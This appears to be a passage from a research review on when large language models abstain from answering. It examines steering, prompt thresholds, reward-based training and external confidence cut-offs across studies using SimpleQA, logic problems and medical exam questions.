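Confidence and later abstention could be correlated because both depend on something else. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule this out with activation steering, adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations while it processes a question. They used Gemma because steering requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4o.

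They built the vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstention option present. For each question, they calculated a margin, which was the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the abstention option. They chose 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, averaged the activations in each group at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted the small-margin average from the large-margin average. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should make it act as it does when the margin is large, and subtracting the vector should do the opposite.

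Steering with the vector changed how often Gemma abstained on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. These are averages over 11 of the model's middle layers.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how the vector had this effect. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence, as steering moves probability between the abstention option and the real answers. They attribute another 26% to changes in the decision rule, which make the model more or less willing to abstain at the same level of confidence in its best answer.

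The steering result is good evidence that Gemma has an internal direction that controls abstention. It is weaker evidence that this direction represents uncertainty about the answer, because the researchers defined the steering vector partly by the model's confidence in the abstention option. A vector that made the model more or less likely to choose that option, regardless of its uncertainty about the answer, could have produced the same result.

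The mediation analysis has a similar problem. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had a higher probability than every real answer. The "confidence" route measures the change in the gap between these probabilities, so we would expect it to account for most of the change in abstention. Confidence in the real answers also rose as confidence in abstaining fell, but this is partly because the five probabilities add up to one.

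Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from the second phase because steering vectors usually come from the setting where they will be used. A vector from the first phase, when the model had no option to abstain, would have more cleanly separated confidence in the answer from willingness to abstain.

Steering changed how often Gemma abstained far more than it changed the accuracy of its answers, which is another reason for caution. As steering raised the share of questions that Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy among those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering left the answers unchanged, Gemma would have correctly answered about half of the extra questions it declined under low-confidence steering.

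### What GPT-4o declined

Of the 1,000 questions in the second phase, GPT-4o got 300 right and 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. When it had to answer every question, it got 637 right. If it gave the same answers in both phases to the questions it didn't decline, the other 337 right answers were all to questions it declined in the second phase. It would then have been right on 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered.

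Under the same assumption, abstention removed 63% of GPT-4o's errors and 53% of its correct answers. Declining 566 questions at random would have removed about 57% of each.

The assumption is not quite true, because GPT-4o's preferred real answer differed from its first-phase choice in 18% of second-phase trials. If 18% of the answered questions changed, all in the same direction, the share of declined questions that it would have got right could be as low as 46% or as high as 73%. Even at 46%, a person receiving the declined questions would often be checking an answer that was already correct.

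Some of those correct answers would have been guesses. A model with no information about the IEEE award can still rule out "Golden Gate" and probably Linus Pauling, then guess between the other two names with an even chance of being right. GPT-4o may well have been uncertain about many of the questions it would have got right. Its abstentions can therefore be a reasonable sign of uncertainty but a poor way to find errors.

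GPT-4o's own choices about when to abstain gave 69.1% accuracy. An external cut-off on its token probabilities could have done better, though perhaps not as well as the estimated 94%. That estimate rests on an AUROC of 0.90, which the researchers report together with their calibration on a separate set of questions. Their supplement gives an AUROC of 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions, which lowers the estimate to about 82%.

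One reason for the gap may be that abstention also follows the model's stated confidence. In all four models, stated confidence and token probability together predicted abstention better than either did alone. In GPT-4o, stated confidence predicted abstention about as well as token probability did, but it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.546, against 0.746 for token probability). A model that relies partly on such a weak signal of correctness will withhold many right answers.

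The prompt's false warning that some questions might have no correct answer may have added to the problem. The researchers also told the models to abstain if they saw no "clearly correct" option, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. A model that acted on the warning could reasonably decline a question even when one option was more likely than not to be right. Every model received the same warning in the second phase, so the experiment cannot show how much of the abstention the warning caused.

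### When an extra option produces abstention

Ling and colleagues varied the prompt. They gave models 1,000 logic problems, each with facts and a conclusion to mark as true or false. Half came from FLD, a synthetic dataset with long chains of deduction, and half from FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in ordinary language. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all from 2026. The researchers used modified access supplied by a partner company, and they warn that performance may differ a lot from that of the public versions.

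With "Unknown" added as a third choice, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of problems, all of which had a definite answer. GPT-5.4-nano was affected most. On FLD, its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%, and it abstained on 69.4% of the problems.

Models chose "Triangular" and "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", with no difference larger than 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, whatever its label. However, they still asked the models in these prompts whether the conclusion was true, false or "undetermined", and then listed True, False and Cerulean as the possible outputs. A model could easily work out what the third option was for, and one wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The test therefore shows that the label hardly matters when the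 instructions already supply its meaning, but not that models would pick a random word in a prompt that never mentioned an undetermined answer.

The researchers next took the problems on which a model had abstained, removed the extra option and asked again. The models were right on about 66% of them. This overstates the share they could answer without guessing, because guessing alone gives 50% on a true/false question. If a model can answer a share a of the problems without guessing and guesses the rest, its accuracy is a + (1 − a)/2, so an accuracy of 66% implies that a is 32%. By this estimate, which the researchers also make, the models could answer about a third of the declined problems without guessing.

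Even a third may be too high, because the second request gave the model another attempt and a strong hint that "Unknown" had been wrong. It was a follow-up in the same conversation, where the researchers told the model to pay more attention and said that it could reason the problem out. With this help, GPT-5.4-nano was still right on only 52.5% of the FLD problems it had declined, which is not reliably better than guessing.

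The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A separate language model read the reasoning before each "Unknown" and judged that 40.6% of these passages supported the right answer and 37.4% supported the opposite one. Among the passages that supported either answer, this split is indistinguishable from even, so it gives little evidence that the models usually reached the right answer and then withheld it.

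The published figures also show that the abstentions were fairly selective. Accuracy across the two datasets fell from about 79% to 59% with abstentions counted as errors, but rose to about 91% on the problems the models answered. If their other answers stayed the same, abstention removed about 71% of the errors and 25% of the right answers, a much better trade-off than GPT-4o's on SimpleQA. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a further set of problems whose facts did leave the conclusion open, and they chose it more often as the number of deductive steps grew. An option can greatly increase abstention while the model's difficulty with a problem still influences whether it abstains.

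Another reason to be careful about calling these choices abstentions is that "undetermined" is a possible answer about the facts in a logic problem, and both original datasets use it as one. In one FLD example, GPT-5.4-nano proved the conclusion in five steps when it had to choose true or false. With "Unknown" available, it missed part of the chain and concluded that nobody could derive the statement from the facts. This was a logical error, and the model may have been quite confident in it. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", models attributed at least 94.6% of their choices to the problem being unanswerable, and few or none to its being too hard for them. Ling and colleagues present this as a failure of self-knowledge, but we would also expect it if the models had simply given the wrong answer.

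Training also seems to contribute. In versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, adding the option sharply raised the score for "Unknown" in the last layers. The rise was largest after supervised instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, instruction-tuned versions abstained more than untuned versions, but there was almost no difference in the two larger models.

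### Multiple-choice and medical questions

On questions with four ordinary options, "Unknown" had little effect. Ling and colleagues tested four such datasets, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. One was MedQA, the medical exam dataset that MedAbstain also uses.

| Model on MedQA | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.2% | 92.6% | 0.6% |
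| GPT-5.4-nano | 82.8% | 79.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 97.1% | 94.3% | 1.0% |

The danger here is that models abstain too rarely. GPT-5.4-nano got more than 17% of the questions wrong when it had to answer, but declined only 2.5% when it was allowed to abstain. None of the three models was more accurate on the questions it answered when it could abstain than when it had to answer everything. On LogiQA, a harder test of reasoning, GPT-5.4-nano was right about half the time and abstained on 5.6% of questions.

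Abstention on the logic problems stayed about the same when the answers were lettered A for true, B for false and C for unknown, so lettering does not explain the difference between the two types of question. A more likely explanation is that "Unknown" is a natural answer to a question about what follows from a set of facts, whereas an exam question with four diagnoses strongly implies that one of them is right.

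Small models can be unsure of an answer and still not abstain. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on general multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with "I don't know" as a fifth. The models rarely chose "I don't know", but they often switched to a different answer. On one dataset, a Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another answer.

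The researchers used this instability to build an external rule that withholds an answer whenever the answer changes. Their averages imply that the rule withheld about 29% of answers and that 68% of those were wrong, compared with 40% of all answers. The instability therefore contained usable information about uncertainty that the models' explicit abstentions mostly did not reflect.

Among medical studies, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, by Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict the link between abstention and uncertainty most directly. They gave early 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about 24,500 questions generated from a database of published medical research. Most were numerical, such as choosing the range that contains the frequency of a symptom in a disorder, and all had an "I do not know" option. Claude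 answered 64% of the numerical questions and got 61% of those right, while GPT-4 answered 96% and got 57% of those right.

Avnat and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often either model answered questions in an area of medicine and how accurate it was in that area (ρ = 0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4). We would expect a positive correlation if the models abstained where their knowledge was weak. Avnat and colleagues conclude that a model's willingness to answer does not reliably predict its accuracy.

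Like MedAbstain's charts, this test compares averages, in this case across categories of disorder, so it is weak evidence about individual questions. It also has little statistical power. The reported p-values imply about 14 categories, and a correlation across so few would have to exceed roughly 0.54 to be significant. GPT-4's correlation of 0.43 is in the expected direction and could reflect a real association.

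In the same paper, Claude and GPT-4 both answered 13,867 of the numerical questions, and GPT-4 was right on 8,255 of them (60%). GPT-4 also answered 7,348 numerical questions that Claude declined, and was right on 3,783 of those (51%). The eight-point gap suggests that Claude was somewhat more likely to decline harder questions, although difficulty for GPT-4 is only an indirect measure of Claude's own uncertainty.

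People, like models, can gain only a little accuracy by abstaining. On a sample of 100 numerical questions, Avnat and colleagues found that Claude's accuracy was 64% with the option to abstain and 59% without it, and GPT-4's was 56% and 53%. Neither difference was significant. Two physicians and four medical students scored 82% on the questions they chose to answer and 78% when they also had to guess the rest.

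The variation persists in newer models. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on 500 medical exam questions. One test replaced the correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and the models differed widely in how often they chose it. This test doesn't isolate uncertainty, because a model that knows the missing answer might still pick "insufficient information" because the other three options are wrong.

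A second test kept the correct answer and added increasingly strong warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy hardly changed, with GPT-5's staying between 82% and 84%. The models had no option to abstain in this test, so it shows only that a cautious prompt need not change which answer a model picks.

### How far the results fit together

Most of these findings are compatible if abstention depends on both a model's confidence and a cut-off that the prompt and training can change. Confidence then influences which questions the model declines, and the cut-off influences how many. Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention in much this way. A cut-off that differs between models would explain why the same prompt led Llama to decline 4% of questions and DeepSeek 82%. A low cut-off, which lets uncertain answers through, would also explain why models with a plain "Unknown"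 option gave many wrong answers on MedQA and almost never abstained.

Uncertainty explains the true/false results less well. Ling and colleagues did not measure each model's confidence before adding the "Unknown" option, so their data can't show whether the models declined the problems they were least sure about. The effect of difficulty suggests they often did. But some of the "Unknown" responses were probably confident wrong answers, which a confidence cut-off would not explain.

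How often a model abstains is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the options it was given. If a hospital changed the wording from "choose the best answer" to "answer only if you are sure", its staff might receive many more questions even though the model's medical knowledge was the same. A model that almost never abstains may be accurate, or it may have a very low confidence cut-off for answering. To tell which, the hospital would need a measure of confidence that does not depend on whether the model abstains, and questions with known answers to test it on.

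## Can a model be told or trained to abstain at the right point?

Prompts and training can both make a model abstain far more often, but neither has reliably made a model abstain at a chosen level of confidence, such as whenever it is less than 75% sure. An external cut-off gives more control over how many questions the model answers, but it can do harm when the questions differ from those used to set it.

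The proposal to state the level of confidence in the prompt comes from an argument about how developers grade models.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such answers to two stages of model development.

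In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and some of these appear only once, perhaps in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a pretrained model's error rate on patternless facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

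Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Developers who choose between models by their test scores will therefore tend to choose the ones that guess.

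Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked ten influential benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models from 2025 and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, this time without answer options. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

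GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When prompted to always guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have been right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined. The corresponding estimate for GPT-4o on multiple-choice SimpleQA questions was 60%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because guessing is much easier with four options.

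### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors in tests and telling the model the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero. A model with probability p of being correct then scores p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). They call this value the threshold t. A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 75%. An equivalent rule gives one point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Their prompt uses this second rule and explicitly tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t.

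Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier models in February 2026. The table shows results for a threshold of 50%, where the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The last column shows results for a simple external check, used without stating the rule. The model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree, and the system withholds the answer if they do not.

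| Model | Right, no rule | Wrong, no rule | Net score, no rule | Net score, rule stated | Net score, external check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

(The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the rounded scores.)

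Stating the rule helped all four models. The external check helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than stating the rule did, and helped the other two about as much, but it needs a second answer and a judging step for every question. The check also lowered plain accuracy in every model (from 71% to 61% in Gemini, for example), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, which is some evidence that they used it. But without the external check, they still answered too many questions at thresholds of 75% and 90%, where each scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question. At the 75% threshold, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

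Recent models differ widely in how readily they abstain. Without any rule, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. Later models do not always abstain more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 57% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy at the time, but the website Live in the Future reports that the model's hallucination rate was close to 90%.

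Artificial Analysis calculates that rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, so it does not mean that nine in ten of the model's answers were wrong. For GPT-5.5, it works out to roughly 38% of all questions answered wrong and 5% declined or only partly answered. The figure dates from the spring of 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since. It also measures how often the model declines by default, which can differ from how it responds to a stated threshold.

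### Raising the stakes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty for a wrong answer changed. Their test, RiskEval, gives one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and varies the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. The break-even probability of being right therefore runs from 9% to 99%. A model that answered only when its confidence exceeded that probability would answer nearly everything at the lowest penalty and very few hard questions at the highest.

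On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, models abstained at nearly the same rate across that range of penalties. Their stated confidence also changed little, as it should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

The researchers then withheld every answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the break-even probability, instead of letting the model decide whether to abstain. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's utility, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models in the comparison improved.

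However, all ten models still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano came closest, rising from −0.688 to −0.004. It also had the lowest average confidence, so the cut-off probably withheld most of its answers. When nearly every answer loses points, withholding more of them can raise the score a lot. The remaining losses came from overconfidence. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% and differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points.

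It is unclear why these models ignored the stakes while the four in the SimpleQA test responded to them. The questions differed, and many of the models in RiskEval were smaller or cheaper versions. The wording may also matter, since Kalai and colleagues stated the required probability while Wang and colleagues varied a penalty.

GPT-4o's response to stated thresholds was intermediate. In the last phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They told it to rate its confidence silently and to answer only if that confidence was above the threshold. Otherwise it was to pick a fifth option, asking an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice.

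GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined. The threshold and that confidence had effects of about the same size. However, the model put its cut-off in the wrong place. Ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

T₅₀ ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

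with everything in percent. A model that followed the instruction would have T₅₀ equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o's T₅₀ was about 46%, so it often declined questions that it should have answered. With both its confidence and the threshold at 80%, the fitted equation implies that it abstained about three-quarters of the time. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that it abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%.

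Here the model erred towards caution, perhaps partly because the prompt set no penalty for asking the oracle. Each 10-point rise in the threshold increased accuracy among answered questions by only about 1.1 percentage points. A hospital that raised the threshold from 50% to 90% would therefore send many more questions to its staff and gain only four or five points of accuracy on those the model still answered.

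With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention. Gemma's response to a threshold therefore depended on wording that didn't change the prompt's meaning.

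### Payoffs, confidence and principles together

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted the model to state its confidence along with its answer. The same prompt included five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, and the payoffs for each kind of response. In the main test, these were 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is higher than the 0.4 for abstaining when p is above 70%.

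Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked it for its best guess, so they could measure how many right answers each method withheld. Earlier studies only allow an estimate of this number. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects.

| Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Share of errors withheld | Share of right answers withheld |
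|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| External cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

I-CALM made the model much more selective than it was without instructions, but an external cut-off with the same coverage did slightly better. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, I-CALM did better than a cut-off based on stated confidence. Averaged over the three models, the gap between the share of errors withheld and the share of right answers withheld was 28.7% larger with I-CALM than with the best external cut-off.

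Zong and colleagues criticise the plain "I don't know" instruction for causing too much abstention. That is clearly true of Llama-3-8B, which answered only 0.2% of questions under that instruction. For GPT-5 mini, it depends on how wrong answers and abstentions are scored. I-CALM moved the model towards the behaviour rewarded by the payoffs stated in its prompt, but the model still scored about 0.34 points per question on those payoffs, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by never answering. With the plain instruction, it scored about 0.45 on the same payoffs.

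### More abstention without more obedience

If a model abstains more after reading a rule with a threshold, it may be following the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon set out to separate the two. Three things are necessary for a model to follow a stated threshold with good results:

- abstaining is an available reply
- the model applies the threshold to a probability of being correct
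- the model has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it

Moon tested four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three stages of its training. Half the questions came from PopQA and half from TriviaQA, and the prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording. Some prompts added a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain".

At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows abstention rates for the final versions of the four models and for two other models that Moon tested, along with the average for all 12 versions.

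| Model | Rule only, t = 50% | Rule only, t = 90% | With added line, t = 50% | With added line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

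With the added line, the abstention rate was 93% and had little room to rise, so the flat result is not conclusive by itself. But Phi-4's rate had plenty of room to rise and increased by only about three points. Without the line, the average rate fell as the threshold rose, although the rule requires it to rise.

Responses to individual questions gave stronger evidence that models were not following the stated threshold. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90% if its belief about the answer stays the same. Without the added line, versions broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and some did so on as many as 40%. With the line, such reversals were rare.

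Other changes in wording affected how often the model abstained more than changing the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 75%, the model abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. With no threshold, just a sentence allowing it to say "I don't know", it abstained 55% of the time. This fits Ling and colleagues' finding that an extra option can produce abstention by itself.

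To test whether the models could apply a threshold, Moon showed each one its own earlier answer with a stated probability that it was correct, such as 70%, then gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about three points between thresholds of 50% and 90%. They could apply a threshold to a probability in the prompt without applying it to their own uncertainty.

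These models are all small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When Moon tried questions from a version of SimpleQA, the four final models did not detectably abstain more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did. The results are therefore a poor guide to the largest models, but they do show that a high abstention rate does not prove that a model is following the stated threshold.

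Without the added line, a large share of the replies that the grading model counted as abstentions did not open with a statement that the model was declining to answer. In three of the four model families, this was true of nearly all abstentions. A deferral system that looked for "I don't know" at the start of a reply would have missed them and passed them on as answers.

### An external threshold on new questions

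Moon also applied the threshold outside the models, using each model's P(True) for its own answer as the confidence score. The raw scores were badly calibrated, and applying a 75% threshold to them did worse than abstaining on everything. Moon therefore used questions with known answers to convert each raw score into the accuracy usually observed at that score.

When these questions came from the same mixture as the test questions, the external threshold worked well at 50%. Models using it answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right, while models with the added line answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. The external threshold scored higher because it led to many more answers, and Moon found no clear sign that it selected questions better. At 75% the difference in score was too small to interpret, and at 90% both methods produced so few answers that they scored about the same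 as never answering.

The conversion did not always carry over from one set of questions to another. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, it let through 29% of the answers and did worse than both abstaining on everything and using the prompt with the added line. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it abstained too often but still did better than the prompt at a threshold of 50%.

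This is likely because PopQA asks about more obscure subjects, so the same raw score corresponds to a lower chance of being right. A threshold set on common medical questions could fail in the same way when a clinic starts asking about rare diseases. The model would still answer fewer questions at a higher threshold, but nothing in the rule would show that the threshold no longer matched the real error rate.

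The number of questions used for the conversion mattered too. In a separate test with the released OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, the external threshold did not beat abstaining on everything when the conversion used 100 labelled questions. It was slightly better with 200, and improved only a little more with 2,540.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train the model to abstain. In R-Tuning, a 2024 method, researchers ask the model a set of training questions, label the ones beyond its knowledge as questions to decline, and fine-tune it on those labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that the labels are expensive to collect and describe only the version of the model that produced them. If further training teaches the model new facts, some questions it can now answer will still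 be labeled as ones to decline.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the answers the model gives during training. TruthRL, one such method, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic, this rewards answering when the probability of being right is above 50%. Changing the reward for abstaining should move that threshold.

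*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models, and that the size of the reward controlled this trade-off. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained models using TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions the models answered barely changed.

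A developer might choose a reward to suit a particular hospital and still get a model that answers about as often as before. Other work has linked this to the training process. If a model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, so training provides no signal to teach it to answer again.

Even if the reward set the right threshold for abstaining, the model would have only one. A clinic that wanted to be stricter about drug doses than about appointment advice would need two models, or one that could take its threshold from the prompt. Moon tried to train the second kind by fine-tuning OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. For each question and threshold, the target response was an answer if the model's recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

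The model did not learn a general rule. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A second model, trained with four thresholds, did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But at 75% it still did no better than abstaining on everything.

The abstention both models had learned was also fragile. At a threshold of 75%, the first model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. The second model also answered 93% with that sentence added. If a hospital trained a model to abstain, a seemingly harmless change to the prompt could make it answer nearly every question.

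The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the model scored worse than constant abstention before the training and better after it. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run, but OLMo's failure may not apply to other models. Moon also cites a 2025 study, *Honesty over Accuracy*, in which models that were each trained for one penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Training may therefore work best for a fixed level of risk.

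### Training the confidence instead

Another approach is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately and let software apply the cut-off for abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The average Brier score is

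p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by stating q = p. If the reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, a model that does this earns p² on average. This average rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This reward removes the incentive to bluff, and a hospital could later change the cut-off without retraining the model.

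In practice, a model may not learn to tell its strong answers from its weak ones. Moon tried a simpler form of this training, fine-tuning models to state their recalibrated P(True) as a percentage. Two of the three trained copies of OLMo 3 stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. Their average calibration improved because the original model had stated near certainty almost every time, but a percentage that hardly varies can't be used to choose which answers to defer. Qwen2.5-7B learned to use 14 different values, and a 75% threshold on its stated confidence did better than always abstaining.

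### Separating knowledge from abstention

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it has become better at declining or better at answering. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues compare methods at the same coverage and count how many errors each one removes by correcting answers and how many by withholding them.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a system withholds 30 of its answers. If 25 of the withheld answers were wrong, 15 errors remain among the other 70, an error rate of 21%. If training also corrects five of those 15 errors, the error rate falls to 14%. Someone who saw only the lower rate might credit the model's decisions to abstain, although the drop from 21% to 14% came entirely from better answers.

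Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% with an external cut-off on semantic entropy and 59.5% with one on the original model's token probabilities. By this measure, TruthRL was no better than the semantic entropy cut-off at choosing what to decline. Its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

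The researchers therefore trained models only to answer accurately, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then added an external cut-off on a confidence score, which came from a probe of the model's activations. At the same coverage, this method, called TAPS, had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, another reinforcement learning method.

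TAPS beat TruthRL by only a small margin, winning 17 of 27 comparisons. The practical advantage of TAPS is that a user can change the coverage by moving the cut-off, while a model trained with TruthRL has a fixed coverage. Most of the improvement came from the accuracy training, which lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons with an external cut-off on the original model.

Training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence signals less useful. The probe kept most of its ability to separate right from wrong answers, but only after the researchers refitted it to the newly trained model. An external cut-off can therefore stop working when a developer updates the model or when the questions change, and either change would require a new set of questions with known answers.

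## How well do uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones in medicine?

On multiple-choice medical questions, the better uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.8 to 0.9 for many of the stronger models. Asking a model to state its confidence works much less well. Uncertainty scores probably also work less well when the model writes its own answer, which is closer to how a clinician would use it, but few medical studies have tested this.

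### An early deferral curve

Google researchers Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) reported an early test in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. They had Flan-PaLM 540B, the general model underlying their medical model Med-PaLM, reason through each MedQA question 41 times, and they counted how many runs gave the same answer. If too few runs agreed, they withheld the answer. When they deferred 45% of the questions, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

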